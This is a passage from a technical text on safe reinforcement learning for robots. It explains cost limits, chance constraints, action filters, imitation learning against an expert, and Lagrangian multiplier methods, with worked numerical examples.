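A limit on the expected total and a chance constraint with the same threshold do not imply each other. The policy whose total is 250 in one episode in ten meets the limit on the expected total but breaks the chance constraint. A policy whose total is 24 in 95% of episodes and 1,000 in the rest meets the chance constraint, but its expected total is 72.8. An expected total of at most 1.25 does guarantee the chance constraint, because by Markov's inequality the probability that Z exceeds 25 is at most E[Z]/25, which is then at most 5%.

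Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove a similar result for entering an unsafe state. The probability of entering one at least once is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so limiting the undiscounted expected number to δ also limits the probability to δ. This can be far stricter than necessary. A robot that gets stuck in a forbidden zone for 100 steps in one episode in a hundred has a failure probability of 0.01 but an expected count of 1. To lower the count to 0.01, it could get stuck only once in 10,000 episodes. If the first violation ends the episode, the two quantities are equal.

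In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) calculated how much discounting weakens the guarantee. Their example aims for a failure probability of at most 5% over 200 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. Spreading the 5% evenly over the steps and discounting gives a limit of 0.0217 on the discounted number of violations. But a violation on the last step has a weight of only 0.135, so a policy that fails only there can fail in 16% of episodes and still meet the limit. With 500 steps, the bound on the failure probability exceeds 100%, so the limit no longer guarantees anything.

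Lowering the limit to 0.0068 restores the 5% guarantee for 200 steps, but a policy that fails on its first step is then allowed to do so in at most 0.68% of episodes. Mestres and colleagues still limited a discounted expected total when training their robots, because limiting the probability directly tended to stall learning.

Wachi and colleagues also show how to rewrite a limit on total cost as a limit at each step, where the step's cost must not exceed the remaining budget. If the limit is on the expected total, both the cost and the remaining budget are averages over episodes. The two forms are equivalent, but the budget at each step depends on the costs the policy has already incurred. Per-step limits fixed in advance are stricter. For example, a limit of 0.1 on each of ten steps rules out a policy that always incurs a cost of 1 on the fifth step and none on the others, even though its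 total cost equals the sum of the limits.

### Building in a safety margin

A policy trained to sit exactly at a limit will exceed it if the training involves any error. The simplest margin is a lower limit. Achiam and colleagues instead changed the cost, in a method they call *cost shaping*:

C⁺(s, a, s′) = C(s, a, s′) + Δ(s, a, s′)

Here s′ is the next state and Δ is never negative. In their tests, Δ is the probability that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, as predicted by a small neural network that they updated throughout training. The number of steps was 5 for a simple point-shaped robot on the circle task and 20 for the four-legged robot and the humanoid.

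Suppose the predicted probabilities on the last three steps before the boundary are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Approaching the boundary then adds 1.6 to the total cost, even if the robot turns back in time. The original cost was zero on these steps, so it gave no training signal until the robot crossed the boundary.

Since C⁺ is never below C, a policy that meets the limit on C⁺ also meets it on C. This holds even if the predictions are poor, although a network that always predicts zero provides no margin. Achiam and colleagues needed the margin because their policy update relies on approximations, which can push the cost over the limit. When they trained with and without C⁺, it compensated for almost all of this excess, and the policies trained without it still came close to meeting the limit.

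A margin can also be based on distance alone. The robot navigation paper uses two distance thresholds around obstacles. The robot incurs a cost when it comes within the outer one, and coming within the inner one counts as a collision and ends the episode. Mestres and colleagues use a cost that rises smoothly as a safe state gets closer to the boundary. Neither method needs a learned predictor, but the designer must be able to measure the distance to danger.

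### Limits and action filters

A limit affects which policy training produces. Once the robot is running, nothing in the limit stops an unsafe action. An *action filter* checks each action just before the robot carries it out and replaces it if it is unsafe. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, study filters that choose the nearest safe action:

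filtered action = the safe action u′ that minimises ½‖u′ − u‖²

where u is the action the policy proposed. An action counts as safe only if some way of continuing afterwards satisfies the constraint at every later step. Given a correct set of safe actions, the filter guarantees safety during training as well as afterwards, which an expected limit does not.

The main difficulty is obtaining that set, which usually requires a model of how the robot moves and how large the disturbances can be. Filters can also interfere with learning. If the highest safe speed is 2 metres per second, proposals of 3 and 9 both become 2 and earn the same reward, so training does not favour 3, even though it is closer to the limit. Markgraf and colleagues call this *action aliasing*. A common remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward in proportion to the size of the correction.

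A filter does not make the underlying policy good at the task within the safe region. If the policy was trained without regard to safety, it may keep choosing actions that would leave that region while the filter keeps correcting them, which Rao and colleagues say makes the movement jittery. On 11 simulated tasks in which an adversary disturbed the robot, they compared a learned filter with their own method, which trains one policy for both reward and safety at every state. The filter's average cost never exceeded 0.35 per episode, but it earned less reward than their method on 10 tasks, including a hopping task where it scored 1,170 against 3,267.

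### When an expected limit is the wrong tool

A limit on expected harm suits harms that accumulate and can be averaged, such as wear on a joint, energy use or minor faults across a fleet. It is a poor choice when a single violation is unacceptable, or when each episode affects a different person. A treatment policy that meets a limit on average side effects may still harm a few patients severely. A CVaR or chance constraint reduces that risk, but some patients may still be seriously harmed.

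Setting the limit on expected cost to zero forbids violations altogether, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if violations have probability zero. But no policy can then be strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails and the theorem on the duality gap no longer applies. Rao and colleagues set the limit to zero in their tests, and PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method with an adjustable multiplier, had an average cost above zero on all 11 tasks. Their own method's average cost never exceeded 0.03.

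Wachi and colleagues note that requiring safety with probability 1 usually lowers the reward, and that the widely used software libraries mostly cover limits on the total, either expected or in every episode. But the algorithms that guarantee safety during training mostly work with limits at every step. A designer can also use a filter for the few actions that must never happen and an expected limit for the rest. For example, a factory arm could have a filter on joint torque and an expected limit on wear.

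## Writing a limit on distance from an expert

A safety limit needs a cost function. If nobody can write one down, but an expert already does the task acceptably, the designer can instead require the agent to stay within a set distance of the expert's behaviour. The designer must then choose which aspects of behaviour to compare and how to combine the differences into one number. These choices determine which of the expert's habits the agent must copy and which hazards the limit covers.

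### Feature expectations

A *feature* is a measurement of the current state, such as a car's speed or whether it is touching another car, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The *feature expectation* of a policy π for a feature φᵢ is the expected discounted total of that measurement:

μᵢ(π) = E[ φᵢ(s₀) + γφᵢ(s₁) + γ²φᵢ(s₂) + … ]

Expected cost has the same formula, so a cost that depends only on the state can serve as a feature. With a discount factor of 0.9, each total lies between 0 and 10. If a driver touches other cars 5% of the time, spread evenly over the trip, the total for contact is 0.5.

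The designer estimates the expert's totals by adding up the discounted values along each demonstrated trajectory and averaging the results. Ending a recording after 46 steps leaves out less than 0.08 from each total at a discount factor of 0.9. Abbeel and Ng estimated 15 totals this way from two minutes of simulated driving. Five features indicated which lane the car was in, counting the verge on each side as a lane, and ten gave the distance to the nearest car in that lane.

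### From matching features to matching returns

Suppose the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features, R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + … + w_kφ_k(s). The weights are unknown, but their absolute values add up to at most 1. The return is then the same weighted sum of the feature expectations, w·μ(π). If μ_E stands for the expert's feature expectations, and the learner's are within a distance ε of them, then

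|J_R(π) − J_R(expert)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε

Here ‖x‖₂ is the length of the vector x, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The second holds because the length of w is never more than the sum of the absolute values of its entries.

For example, if the expert's totals are 7.0 for speed and 0.4 for contact, and the learner's are 6.7 and 0.8, the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. With weights of 0.5 on speed and −0.5 on contact, the expert's return is 3.3 and the learner's is 2.95. No permitted weights can make the returns differ by more than 0.5, so the designer can limit the difference without knowing the weights.

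Abbeel and Ng find a matching policy by repeatedly guessing the reward. They choose the reward weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, train a policy for those weights, and add it to the set. When no weights give the expert a margin above ε, some mixture of the policies in the set is within ε of the expert. The guarantee covers only this match, so the final weights may differ from the expert's own.

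### What closeness guarantees about safety

The same argument works for a cost. If C(s) = v·φ(s) for some weights v, then

J_C(π) ≤ J_C(expert) + ‖v‖₂ ε

The learner therefore meets a cost limit d if the expert's cost is at most d − ‖v‖₂ε. For nonzero v, an expert whose cost is exactly d satisfies this condition only if ε = 0.

The distance also treats all features alike. On a scale of 10, a distance of 1 could come entirely from contact with other cars, so a learner could satisfy the limit while touching another car a tenth of the time, although the expert never did. A designer who cares most about contact should put a tighter bound on that feature alone.

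The gap is more serious when the cost depends on something the features leave out. If the features can account for the cost only to within e at each step, the two policies' expected costs can differ by a further 2e/(1 − γ). At a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 0.05 per step adds 1 to the possible difference. If the features omit a hazard altogether, e can be 1, and the resulting bound of 20 is useless because the expected costs can't differ by more than 10 anyway. For example, if the features cover only lanes, speed and contact with cars, a learner can match an expert driver on all of them and still hit cyclists the expert would avoid.

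### How many demonstrations the guarantee needs

The guarantee assumes that the designer knows the expert's totals, which in practice are estimates. Syed and Schapire state Abbeel and Ng's result on sample size as

m ≥ ( 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² ) · ln( 2k / δ )

where m is the number of trajectories, k the number of features and δ the permitted chance of failure. With 3 features, a discount factor of 0.9, an error of 1 on a scale of 10 and 95% confidence, this is 600 × ln 120, or about 2,900 trajectories.

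Abbeel and Ng's proof allows half of ε for estimation error. To keep the length of the error vector below ε/2, each of the k estimates must be within ε/(2√k) of the true value. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent, bounded numbers misses by more than that. Adding this chance over all the features and setting the sum to δ gives the formula. Under this formula, halving the permitted error quadruples the number of trajectories. With the rover's discount factor of 0.99, limiting the error to 1 on a scale of 100 would take about 287,000 trajectories.

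The formula covers the worst case, and far fewer demonstrations can be enough. Abbeel and Ng reproduced recognisable driving styles, each from a single two-minute recording. But a few demonstrations reveal little about rare accidents. A rover operator with a 9.5% chance of crashing on each run has a 5% chance of completing 30 runs without a crash, and a learner trained on those runs would have no sign that the operator ever crashes.

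### Matching copies the expert's faults

The bound on the return works in both directions, so the learner can be neither much worse nor much better than the expert. Abbeel and Ng demonstrated a "nasty" driving style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible. The demonstrator was in collision 11.7% of the time and the learned policy 13.3%. For a "nice" style that avoided other cars, the figures were zero and 0.01%. Both results are successes if the aim is to reproduce a style. When used as a safety limit, however, feature matching can make the learner keep the expert's bad habits even when a safer policy would earn more.

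### Syed and Schapire's one-sided method

Syed and Schapire avoid this by using one more piece of knowledge, the direction in which each feature is good. The designer rewrites the features so that higher is always better, for example by replacing "touching another car" with "not touching another car". The unknown weights are then non-negative and add up to 1. Learning becomes a game in which the learner chooses a mixed policy ψ and an opponent chooses the weights that make it look worst against the expert:

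v* = max over ψ of min over w of ( w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E )

The value v* is never negative, because the best policy for any fixed weights does at least as well as the expert, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem v* stays the same if the opponent chooses the weights first. Since the opponent may put all the weight on one feature, a policy that achieves v* is at least as good as the expert on every feature.

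A linear program could solve a small game of this kind, but here the learner has one option for every non-random policy. An 8-by-8 grid with four moves has 4⁶⁴ of them, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Syed and Schapire instead adapt a multiplicative-weights method, which needs only a way to find a good policy for a given reward:

1. Give every feature a weight of 1, then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
2. Find the best policy for the reward w·φ(s) and compute its feature expectations μ.
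3. Score each feature with gᵢ = ((1 − γ)(μᵢ − μ_E,ᵢ) + 2)/4, which lies between 0 and 1 and is higher the more the policy beats the expert on that feature.
4. Multiply each feature's weight by β to the power gᵢ, where β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)) and T is the planned number of rounds.
5. Repeat from the rescaling for T rounds, then return the mixed policy that draws each of the T policies with equal probability.

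Because β is below 1, a feature loses more weight the better the policy does on it. With three features and 100 rounds, β is 0.871. Suppose the first policy is faster than the expert but touches more cars, with scores of 0.625 for speed and 0.475 for avoiding contact. The update multiplies their weights by 0.917 and 0.936, so the weight on avoiding contact rises about 2% relative to the weight on speed. Over many rounds, weight shifts toward the features on which the policies score low.

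The resulting mixed policy satisfies

J_R(ψ) ≥ J_R(expert) + v* − ε

with high probability, and nothing limits how far it may exceed the expert. The number of rounds grows with ln k, while Abbeel and Ng's method needs a number that grows roughly with k ln k. Going from 3 features to 1,000 multiplies ln k by about 6 and k ln k by about 2,100. The method doesn't always need fewer demonstrations, though. Its sample-size formula has no factor of k in front but allows each source of error at most a third of ε, so it asks for fewer trajectories only when there are more than nine features.

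Syed and Schapire compared the two methods on a simulated three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert always drove at top speed and ignored collisions. The other drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road.

| Policy | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching, fast expert | fast | 1.1 | 0 |
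| Multiplicative weights, fast expert | fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching, bad expert | slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Multiplicative weights, bad expert | medium | 0 | 0 |
| Multiplicative weights, no expert | medium | 0 | 0 |

Feature matching reproduced both experts' behavior, including their faults. The one-sided method removed every collision when it learned from the bad expert, but it produced the same results with no expert. The improvement came from the designer's knowledge that collisions are bad, and the bad expert's demonstrations had no visible effect.

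The fast expert was a harder case because the unknown reward might depend on speed alone, so the learner had to stay as fast as the expert and could reduce collisions only as far as top speed allowed. The resulting 0.5 collisions per second is still terrible driving. The guarantee is that the learner does at least as well as the expert on each feature, so a designer who needs an absolute cap on collisions has to add one.

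### How the choice of features changes the result

If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, the list can include both the feature and its negative. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, proves that this forces the learner to match the expert exactly on that feature. Beating the expert on the feature would mean falling short on its negative, and a policy that achieves v* never falls short on any feature in the list. The designer can therefore choose where the learner may improve on the expert. For example, the designer can list collisions with one sign, so that the learner may have fewer than the expert, and following distance with both, so that the learner has to copy the expert's.

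The features' units also matter. Syed asks whether a car would learn to drive differently if its speed were measured in kilometres per hour instead of miles per hour, and uses a small game to show that rescaling can change which policy is best in the worst case. Euclidean distance has the same weakness, because rescaling a feature changes how much its error counts. A designer should therefore scale the features so that errors of the same size in different features are about equally serious.

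Two methods with the same guarantee can perform differently. Syed compared multiplicative weights with the linear program from the 2008 paper with Bowling and Schapire, using three experts who were each best on one feature and mediocre on the other two. With randomly drawn reward weights, one of these, the fast expert, had an average return of 8.25, compared with 8.84 for the linear program's policy and 9.83 for the multiplicative-weights policy. The order was the same for the other two experts. When an expert is already best on one feature, the worst-case improvement is zero, so the linear program may return any policy that is no worse than the expert on the other features. Syed suspects that multiplicative weights keeps improving those features. In separate tests with optimal experts, the linear program ran much faster than multiplicative weights, sometimes by a factor of about a hundred.

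### How four kinds of distance rank two learners

Other measures of distance don't need hand-picked features, but which learner is closer to the expert can depend on the measure. Suppose an expert driving round a rock passes two metres to the left of it half the time and two metres to the right the other half. One learner always passes on the left. Another drives into the rock in one episode out of twenty and splits the rest evenly between left and right. In the table, the whole manoeuvre counts as a single action.

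| Distance from the expert | Always left | Hits the rock 1 time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in expected crashes | 0 | 0.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence between occupancy measures | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| KL(learner‖expert) | 0.69 | infinite |
| KL(expert‖learner) | infinite | 0.05 |
| Average distance from the nearest demonstrated path | 0 m | 0.1 m |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence adds up the KL divergences of the two distributions from their average. The harmless learner is much further from the expert than the dangerous one is, both on this measure and on KL(expert‖learner). Both distances are large because the harmless learner never passes on the right, even though passing on the left is just as safe.

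### Distance between occupancy measures

Matching a policy's whole occupancy measure amounts to having one feature for every pair of state and action. The guarantee then covers hazards that nobody listed. For any cost between 0 and 1 that depends on state and action, the learner's and expert's expected costs differ by at most

½ Σ |x(s,a) − x_E(s,a)|

where x_E is the expert's occupancy measure. This includes the cyclists, as long as the state records where they are.

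Exact matching fails with a limited number of demonstrations. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, point out that in a large environment the demonstrations miss most state-action pairs, so an exact match would forbid the learner from ever visiting them. They instead minimise the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures, using a second neural network called a *discriminator*. The learner runs its current policy, and the discriminator learns to tell the learner's pairs from the expert's. The discriminator's output becomes a cost that is lower for pairs that look like the expert's. The learner takes a small reinforcement learning step to reduce this cost, and the cycle repeats. If the discriminator can no longer tell the two sets of pairs apart, the occupancy measures match.

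Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control tasks. On the harder ones, the learner almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, however few demonstrations it had. With a humanoid robot it equalled the expert, while direct copying of the expert's actions never passed 60%. Two feature-based methods did worse than random actions with the simulated four-legged Ant robot. These methods came from *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (Ho, Gupta and Ermon, 2016), which shows that Abbeel and Ng's approach and Syed and Schapire's differ only in the set of costs they allow. When that set is too narrow, the learner can do well on every cost in it without behaving like the expert.

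The main drawback is that the learner needs a lot of practice. Ho and Ermon used about as many steps in the environment as it took to train the experts from the true reward. In the real world, each step risks an accident, because the learner doesn't yet behave like the expert.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence also stops being informative when two occupancy measures don't overlap. A robot that always stays one centimetre to the side of the expert's path and one that stays a metre away both get the maximum value, 2 ln 2. The *Wasserstein distance*, which *InfoGAIL* (2017) adopted in place of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, tells them apart. In the form that *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) gives, it is

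W = max over f of ( average of f over the learner's pairs − average of f over the expert's pairs )

where f may change by at most 1 for each unit of distance between pairs. The two robots then have distances of 0.01 and 1. The designer must decide how to measure distance between pairs, for example how many degrees of steering count as much as a metre. A small Wasserstein distance guarantees a similar cost only if the cost changes gradually. At the edge of a cliff, one centimetre may be enough for disaster.

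### KL divergence between action choices

Calculating KL(learner‖expert) requires the expert's probability for whatever action the learner picks, but the designer has only recordings. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, therefore use KL(expert‖learner), which they can estimate from the recorded actions. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, this divergence is

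average of −ln π(a|s) over the demonstrated pairs

A limit of 0.1 on this distance means that the learner gives the expert's actions a geometric average probability of about 0.90. Minimising the distance with no other goal is *behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation, which needs no practice in the environment.

For safety, the two directions differ in how much they penalize actions the expert never takes. For the learner that sometimes hits the rock, KL(learner‖expert) is infinite, but KL(expert‖learner) is only 0.05. A limit on KL(expert‖learner), which is the easy direction to estimate, can therefore allow occasional disasters.

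Averaging over the expert's states also leaves out the states that only the learner reaches. A small steering error may take a car onto the verge, where the expert never drove. The cloned policy has no example to follow there, so its next action is likely to be worse. A learner with a 1% chance of a steering error at each step makes at least one such error in 87% of 200-step episodes.

Papadopoulos and Vouros give the learner a task reward as well, and use a multiplier to maximise it subject to a limit on distance from the expert. They also subtract a term for the randomness of the learner's policy, so it doesn't have to copy every demonstrated action exactly. In their test, the learner tilts a board to roll a marble into a hole without entering forbidden zones, which it can infer only from 40 demonstrated games. It averaged 0.087 violations per game, compared with 1.99 for an ordinary reinforcement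 learner that ignored the demonstrations and 1.54 for a method that inferred a cost from them. But it earned a lower reward than the ordinary learner, −13.46 against −11.31. On a harder board, with seven forbidden circles and two lines, it averaged 1.71 violations per game. All these games started from the same positions as the demonstrations, so they don't show how well the learner does from new ones.

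### When a cloned reference policy becomes overconfident

A designer who wants to use KL(learner‖expert) can first fit a reference policy to the demonstrations and measure the learner's divergence from that. The reference is typically a neural network that outputs a bell curve over actions in each state, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. Away from the demonstrations, σ₀ should be large, because nobody knows what the expert would do there. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) found in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* that σ₀ instead collapsed towards zero, so the network's bell curves were narrowest where it had no data.

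If the learner's curve has mean μ and standard deviation σ, the divergence is

KL(learner‖reference) = ln(σ₀/σ) + ( σ² + (μ − μ₀)² ) / (2σ₀²) − ½

If the means differ by 0.3 and σ is 0.1, the divergence is 4.5 when σ₀ is 0.1 but 497 when σ₀ is 0.01. Its gradient grows in proportion to 1/σ₀², so a few unfamiliar states can dominate training and pull the learner towards the reference's unreliable predictions.

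To check that the variance was the cause, Rudner and colleagues fixed a reference whose average actions achieved 60% of the best performance and changed only its variance. Lower variance made the gradients explode and the returns drop or stall. Setting a minimum variance doesn't solve the problem, because the reference still pulls the policy just as strongly where it has no data. Combining several networks didn't fully prevent the collapse either.

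Their remedy is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data. In a task where a simulated hand opens a door, they gave every reference policy the same average actions and changed only how it estimated its uncertainty. The learner succeeded almost every time with the Gaussian process, but at most 20% of the time with the neural-network alternatives. On a running task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as 15 demonstrations. The extra computation is modest for small datasets but grows quickly with their size, and with 15,000 data points a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12.

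Rudner and colleagues used the divergence as a fixed penalty to speed up learning. An overconfident reference would presumably do more damage under a hard limit, because the learner would have to follow its predictions to satisfy the limit. The Gaussian process, by contrast, lets the learner do almost anything away from the demonstrations, which helps exploration but gives no protection in the unfamiliar states where an accident may be most likely.

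### Distance between trajectories

The most literal way to stay close to an expert is to follow the expert's path. Abbeel and Ng cite work from 1997 in which a robot arm lost reward in proportion to its squared distance from a demonstrated trajectory. This method needs only one demonstration and a way to measure the distance, and it suits tasks where the surroundings are the same each time. Abbeel and Ng note that it fails on a highway because the traffic is different on every trip. An expert might change lanes after ten seconds because of a gap that may not be there next time.

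Comparing the probabilities of whole trajectories avoids this, because a policy can respond to the traffic and still produce each kind of trip as often as the expert does. One such measure is the squared *Hellinger distance*, which adds up (√p − √q)² over all trajectories, where p and q are their probabilities under the two policies. The analysis in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that behavioural cloning keeps it small:

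squared Hellinger distance ≤ 2 ln( N / δ ) / n

Here N is the number of candidate policies, one of which must be the expert's, and n is the number of demonstrated trajectories. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and 95% confidence, the bound is 0.034. The learner's probability of any event during an episode, such as at least one crash, then differs from the expert's by at most 0.19.

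The bound doesn't explicitly depend on episode length, which weakens the standard objection that errors in cloning must compound over time. But if the policy may use a different rule at each step, ln N grows in proportion to the number of steps, so episode length still affects the bound through N. The bound also holds only if the learner starts from the same kinds of situation as the expert and the environment responds in the same way.

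### Imitation research since 2025

The two main approaches to imitation are still the ones from 2016. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, divides methods that learn from recorded states and actions into behavioural cloning and adversarial imitation, and covers many attempts to stabilise Ho and Ermon's method. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), also a survey, describes imitation as matching two occupancy measures and treats the choice of distance as the central question. It still describes cloning as brittle once small errors take the agent outside the demonstrations, so the 2024 result has not settled the debate.

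Some methods now learn from recordings that show only states, such as videos of a person doing the task, which makes closeness harder to define. According to *Learning from Observation* (2025), matching how often the expert visits each state doesn't generally produce similar behaviour. For example, a robot that patrols a loop clockwise visits each place as often as one that goes anticlockwise. Matching the moves from one state to the next would distinguish them, but it assumes that the learner can make the same moves as the expert, which may not be true of a robot with shorter legs than its demonstrator.

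Another line of work deals with experts who make mistakes. Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, let the designer supply a rough guess at the cost function. They look for a cost close to this guess and a policy that is optimal for that cost and performs at least as well under it as the expert. If the guess has no influence, the problem becomes the older one of matching or beating the expert under every cost in a given class. The guess can include more information than Syed and Schapire's signs, for example that a collision is about ten times as bad as leaving the road. But the guess can also be wrong, and the policy is compared with the expert only under a cost that the guess helped to choose.

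## Enforcing a limit with an adjustable penalty

The most widely used way to train a policy to meet a limit is to adjust a multiplier λ, raising it while the cost is above the limit and lowering it while the cost is below. This method works for any limit of the form J_C ≤ d, including a limit on distance from an expert.

### The Lagrangian and its two updates

The method is based on the same expression as the duality gap, called the *Lagrangian*:

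L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ( J_C(π) − d ), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent chooses λ to make this as small as possible. If the policy meets the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves the return J_R. If the policy breaks the limit, the opponent can push the value down without end by raising λ. The policy that does best against this opponent is therefore the best feasible policy, and the constrained problem becomes

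maximise over π the minimum over λ ≥ 0 of L(π, λ)

Since the duality gap is zero, reversing the order of the maximum and the minimum leaves the value unchanged. An algorithm can then hold λ fixed while it improves the policy, and adjust λ afterwards. It alternates between two updates:

1. Improve the policy on the reward r − λc. The term λd is the same for every policy, so it drops out.
2. Measure the cost of the new policy and set λ ← max( 0, λ + η(J_C − d) ).

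The second update is gradient descent with step size η. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_C − d), so each step adds η(J_C − d) to λ. The maximum with zero stops λ from becoming negative, because a negative λ would reward the agent for unsafe behaviour.

### Running the updates on the two-route example

The delivery robot's fast route has a return of 10 and a cost of 0.5, its slow route has a return of 6 and no cost, and the cost limit is 0.2. Suppose λ starts at 0, the step size is 1, and in each round the robot finds the best policy for the current λ. A round on the fast route adds 0.3 to λ, and a round on the slow route subtracts 0.2.

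| Round | λ before | Route | Cost | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | fast | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 27 | 7.8 | fast | 0.5 | 8.1 |
| 28 | 8.1 | slow | 0 | 7.9 |
| 29 | 7.9 | fast | 0.5 | 8.2 |
| 30 | 8.2 | slow | 0 | 8.0 |
| 31 | 8.0 | tie, slow chosen | 0 | 7.8 |
| 32 | 7.8 | fast | 0.5 | 8.1 |

The robot takes the fast route for the first 27 rounds, until the penalty λ passes 8. From then on, the pattern of rounds 28 to 32 repeats forever, with the fast route used in two of every five rounds. The average cost is 0.2 and the average return is 7.6, exactly as in the best feasible policy, but each round either breaks the limit or earns only 6. With a smaller step size of 0.1, λ takes 267 rounds to pass 8, and the robot then still switches between routes because the best policy changes completely when λ crosses 8.

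The average cost over all rounds approaches the limit of 0.2. With a step size of 1, λ is the running total of each round's excess cost, as long as it never hits zero. The average cost after N rounds is therefore 0.2 + λ/N. With λ at 8, that is 0.28 after 100 rounds and 0.208 after 1,000. Many of the method's guarantees rest on the same argument, but they apply to a mixed policy that draws one round's policy at random, and practitioners usually deploy the last round's policy.

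The running total also determines how much harm occurs during training. If λ starts at 0 and has to reach 8, the excess costs must add up to at least 8/η. With a step size of 10, λ reaches 8 in only three rounds. Another option is to start with λ too high. If it starts at 20, the robot takes the slow route for 60 rounds, which is safe but earns less reward than the limit allows.

### Reward Constrained Policy Optimization

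A real robot can't find the best policy for each λ before λ changes again. In Reward Constrained Policy Optimization, Tessler and colleagues update λ, the policy and a *critic* together, but at different speeds. The critic, a neural network that predicts the penalised reward still to come from each state, learns fastest. The policy learns more slowly from the critic's predictions, and λ changes slowest of all. As a result, the policy stays almost constant while the critic learns, and λ stays almost constant while the policy learns.

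The proof requires step sizes that shrink over time. Each sequence of step sizes must have an infinite sum, so that the learned values can move any distance, and a finite sum of squares, so that random errors average out. The ratio of each smaller step size to the next larger one must also tend to zero. For example, the k-th step size could be 1/k for λ, 1/k^0.8 for the policy and 1/k^0.6 for the critic. At the thousandth update, these are 0.001, about 0.004 and about 0.016.

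The algorithm also uses one cost to guide the policy and another to adjust λ. A critic learns by comparing its prediction for one state with the next reward plus its discounted prediction for the next state. This works for discounted totals but not for some other quantities a designer may want to limit, such as average motor torque. Tessler and colleagues therefore train the critic and the policy on a discounted *guiding penalty*, but adjust λ using the limited quantity itself, measured over whole episodes.

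They prove that the algorithm converges with probability 1 to a feasible policy, provided that every local minimum of the guiding penalty meets the real limit. A local minimum is a policy whose penalty no small change can reduce. They give the example of a limit on average torque. A robot that applies no torque minimises the guiding penalty and also meets the limit, so the condition holds if learning can reach that policy from any starting point.

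The assumption can fail when the two costs conflict. Discounting gives late crashes less weight, so learning may get stuck at a policy that only postpones them, and a higher λ will not help. In such cases, Tessler and colleagues suggest estimating the real constraint's gradient from whole episodes, although this estimate is noisier. If the real constraint has local minima that break the limit, the algorithm may settle at one of them, and λ then penalizes violations without ensuring that the limit is met.

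Even when the assumption holds, the theorem guarantees a feasible policy but not the best one. It also doesn't rule out the flipping in the two-route example. The proof relies on theory that applies only if the policy that learning settles on for each λ changes smoothly with λ, and in the example that policy jumps at λ = 8.

Tessler and colleagues compared their algorithm on the rover grid with a version that also adjusted λ but learned from whole episodes without the guiding penalty. They set limits of 0.01 and 0.5 on the probability of hitting a rock. At both limits, the guiding penalty made learning faster and less variable. Both versions adjusted λ, so they compared adjustable penalties with fixed ones in a separate experiment on motor torque.

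In the rover test, λ started at 0.6 to save time. The learning rates were 0.000025 for λ, 0.0005 for the critic and 0.001 for the policy, although the theorem requires the critic to learn fastest. Tessler and colleagues evaluated the policy on 1,024 episodes at a time. A rover with a true crash rate of 1% would crash about 10 times in such a test. Sampling error alone could put its measured rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 1.6%, so one evaluation can't show whether a policy meets the 0.01 limit.

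### PPO-Lagrangian

The usual version today builds on *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps policy updates small by limiting how much each one can gain from changing an action's probability. Ray and colleagues included this combination, called PPO-Lagrangian, as a baseline in their safety benchmark. To their surprise, multiplier methods did much better on the benchmark than Constrained Policy Optimization, which recalculates the penalty weight from scratch at every update.

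Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe an implementation in which each round has four steps:

1. Run the policy for a batch of episodes and record the reward and cost of each step.
2. Update λ from the average cost per episode.
3. Estimate two *advantages* for each action taken, A_R and A_C. These are the extra reward and extra cost that the action brings compared with the policy's average in that state.
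4. Make the actions with a high combined advantage, (A_R − λA_C)/(1 + λ), more likely.

Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing with λ. When λ is 8, the reward has a weight of 1/9 and the cost 8/9. Without the division, a large λ can change the policy so much in one update that learning becomes unstable.

The two advantages come from separate critics because a single critic that predicts r − λc becomes outdated whenever λ changes. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) notes that a large change in λ forces such a critic to relearn everything, which is slow. The paper's method instead predicts which features of the environment the agent will encounter, then derives both reward and cost from that one prediction. It uses λ only when the agent chooses an action.

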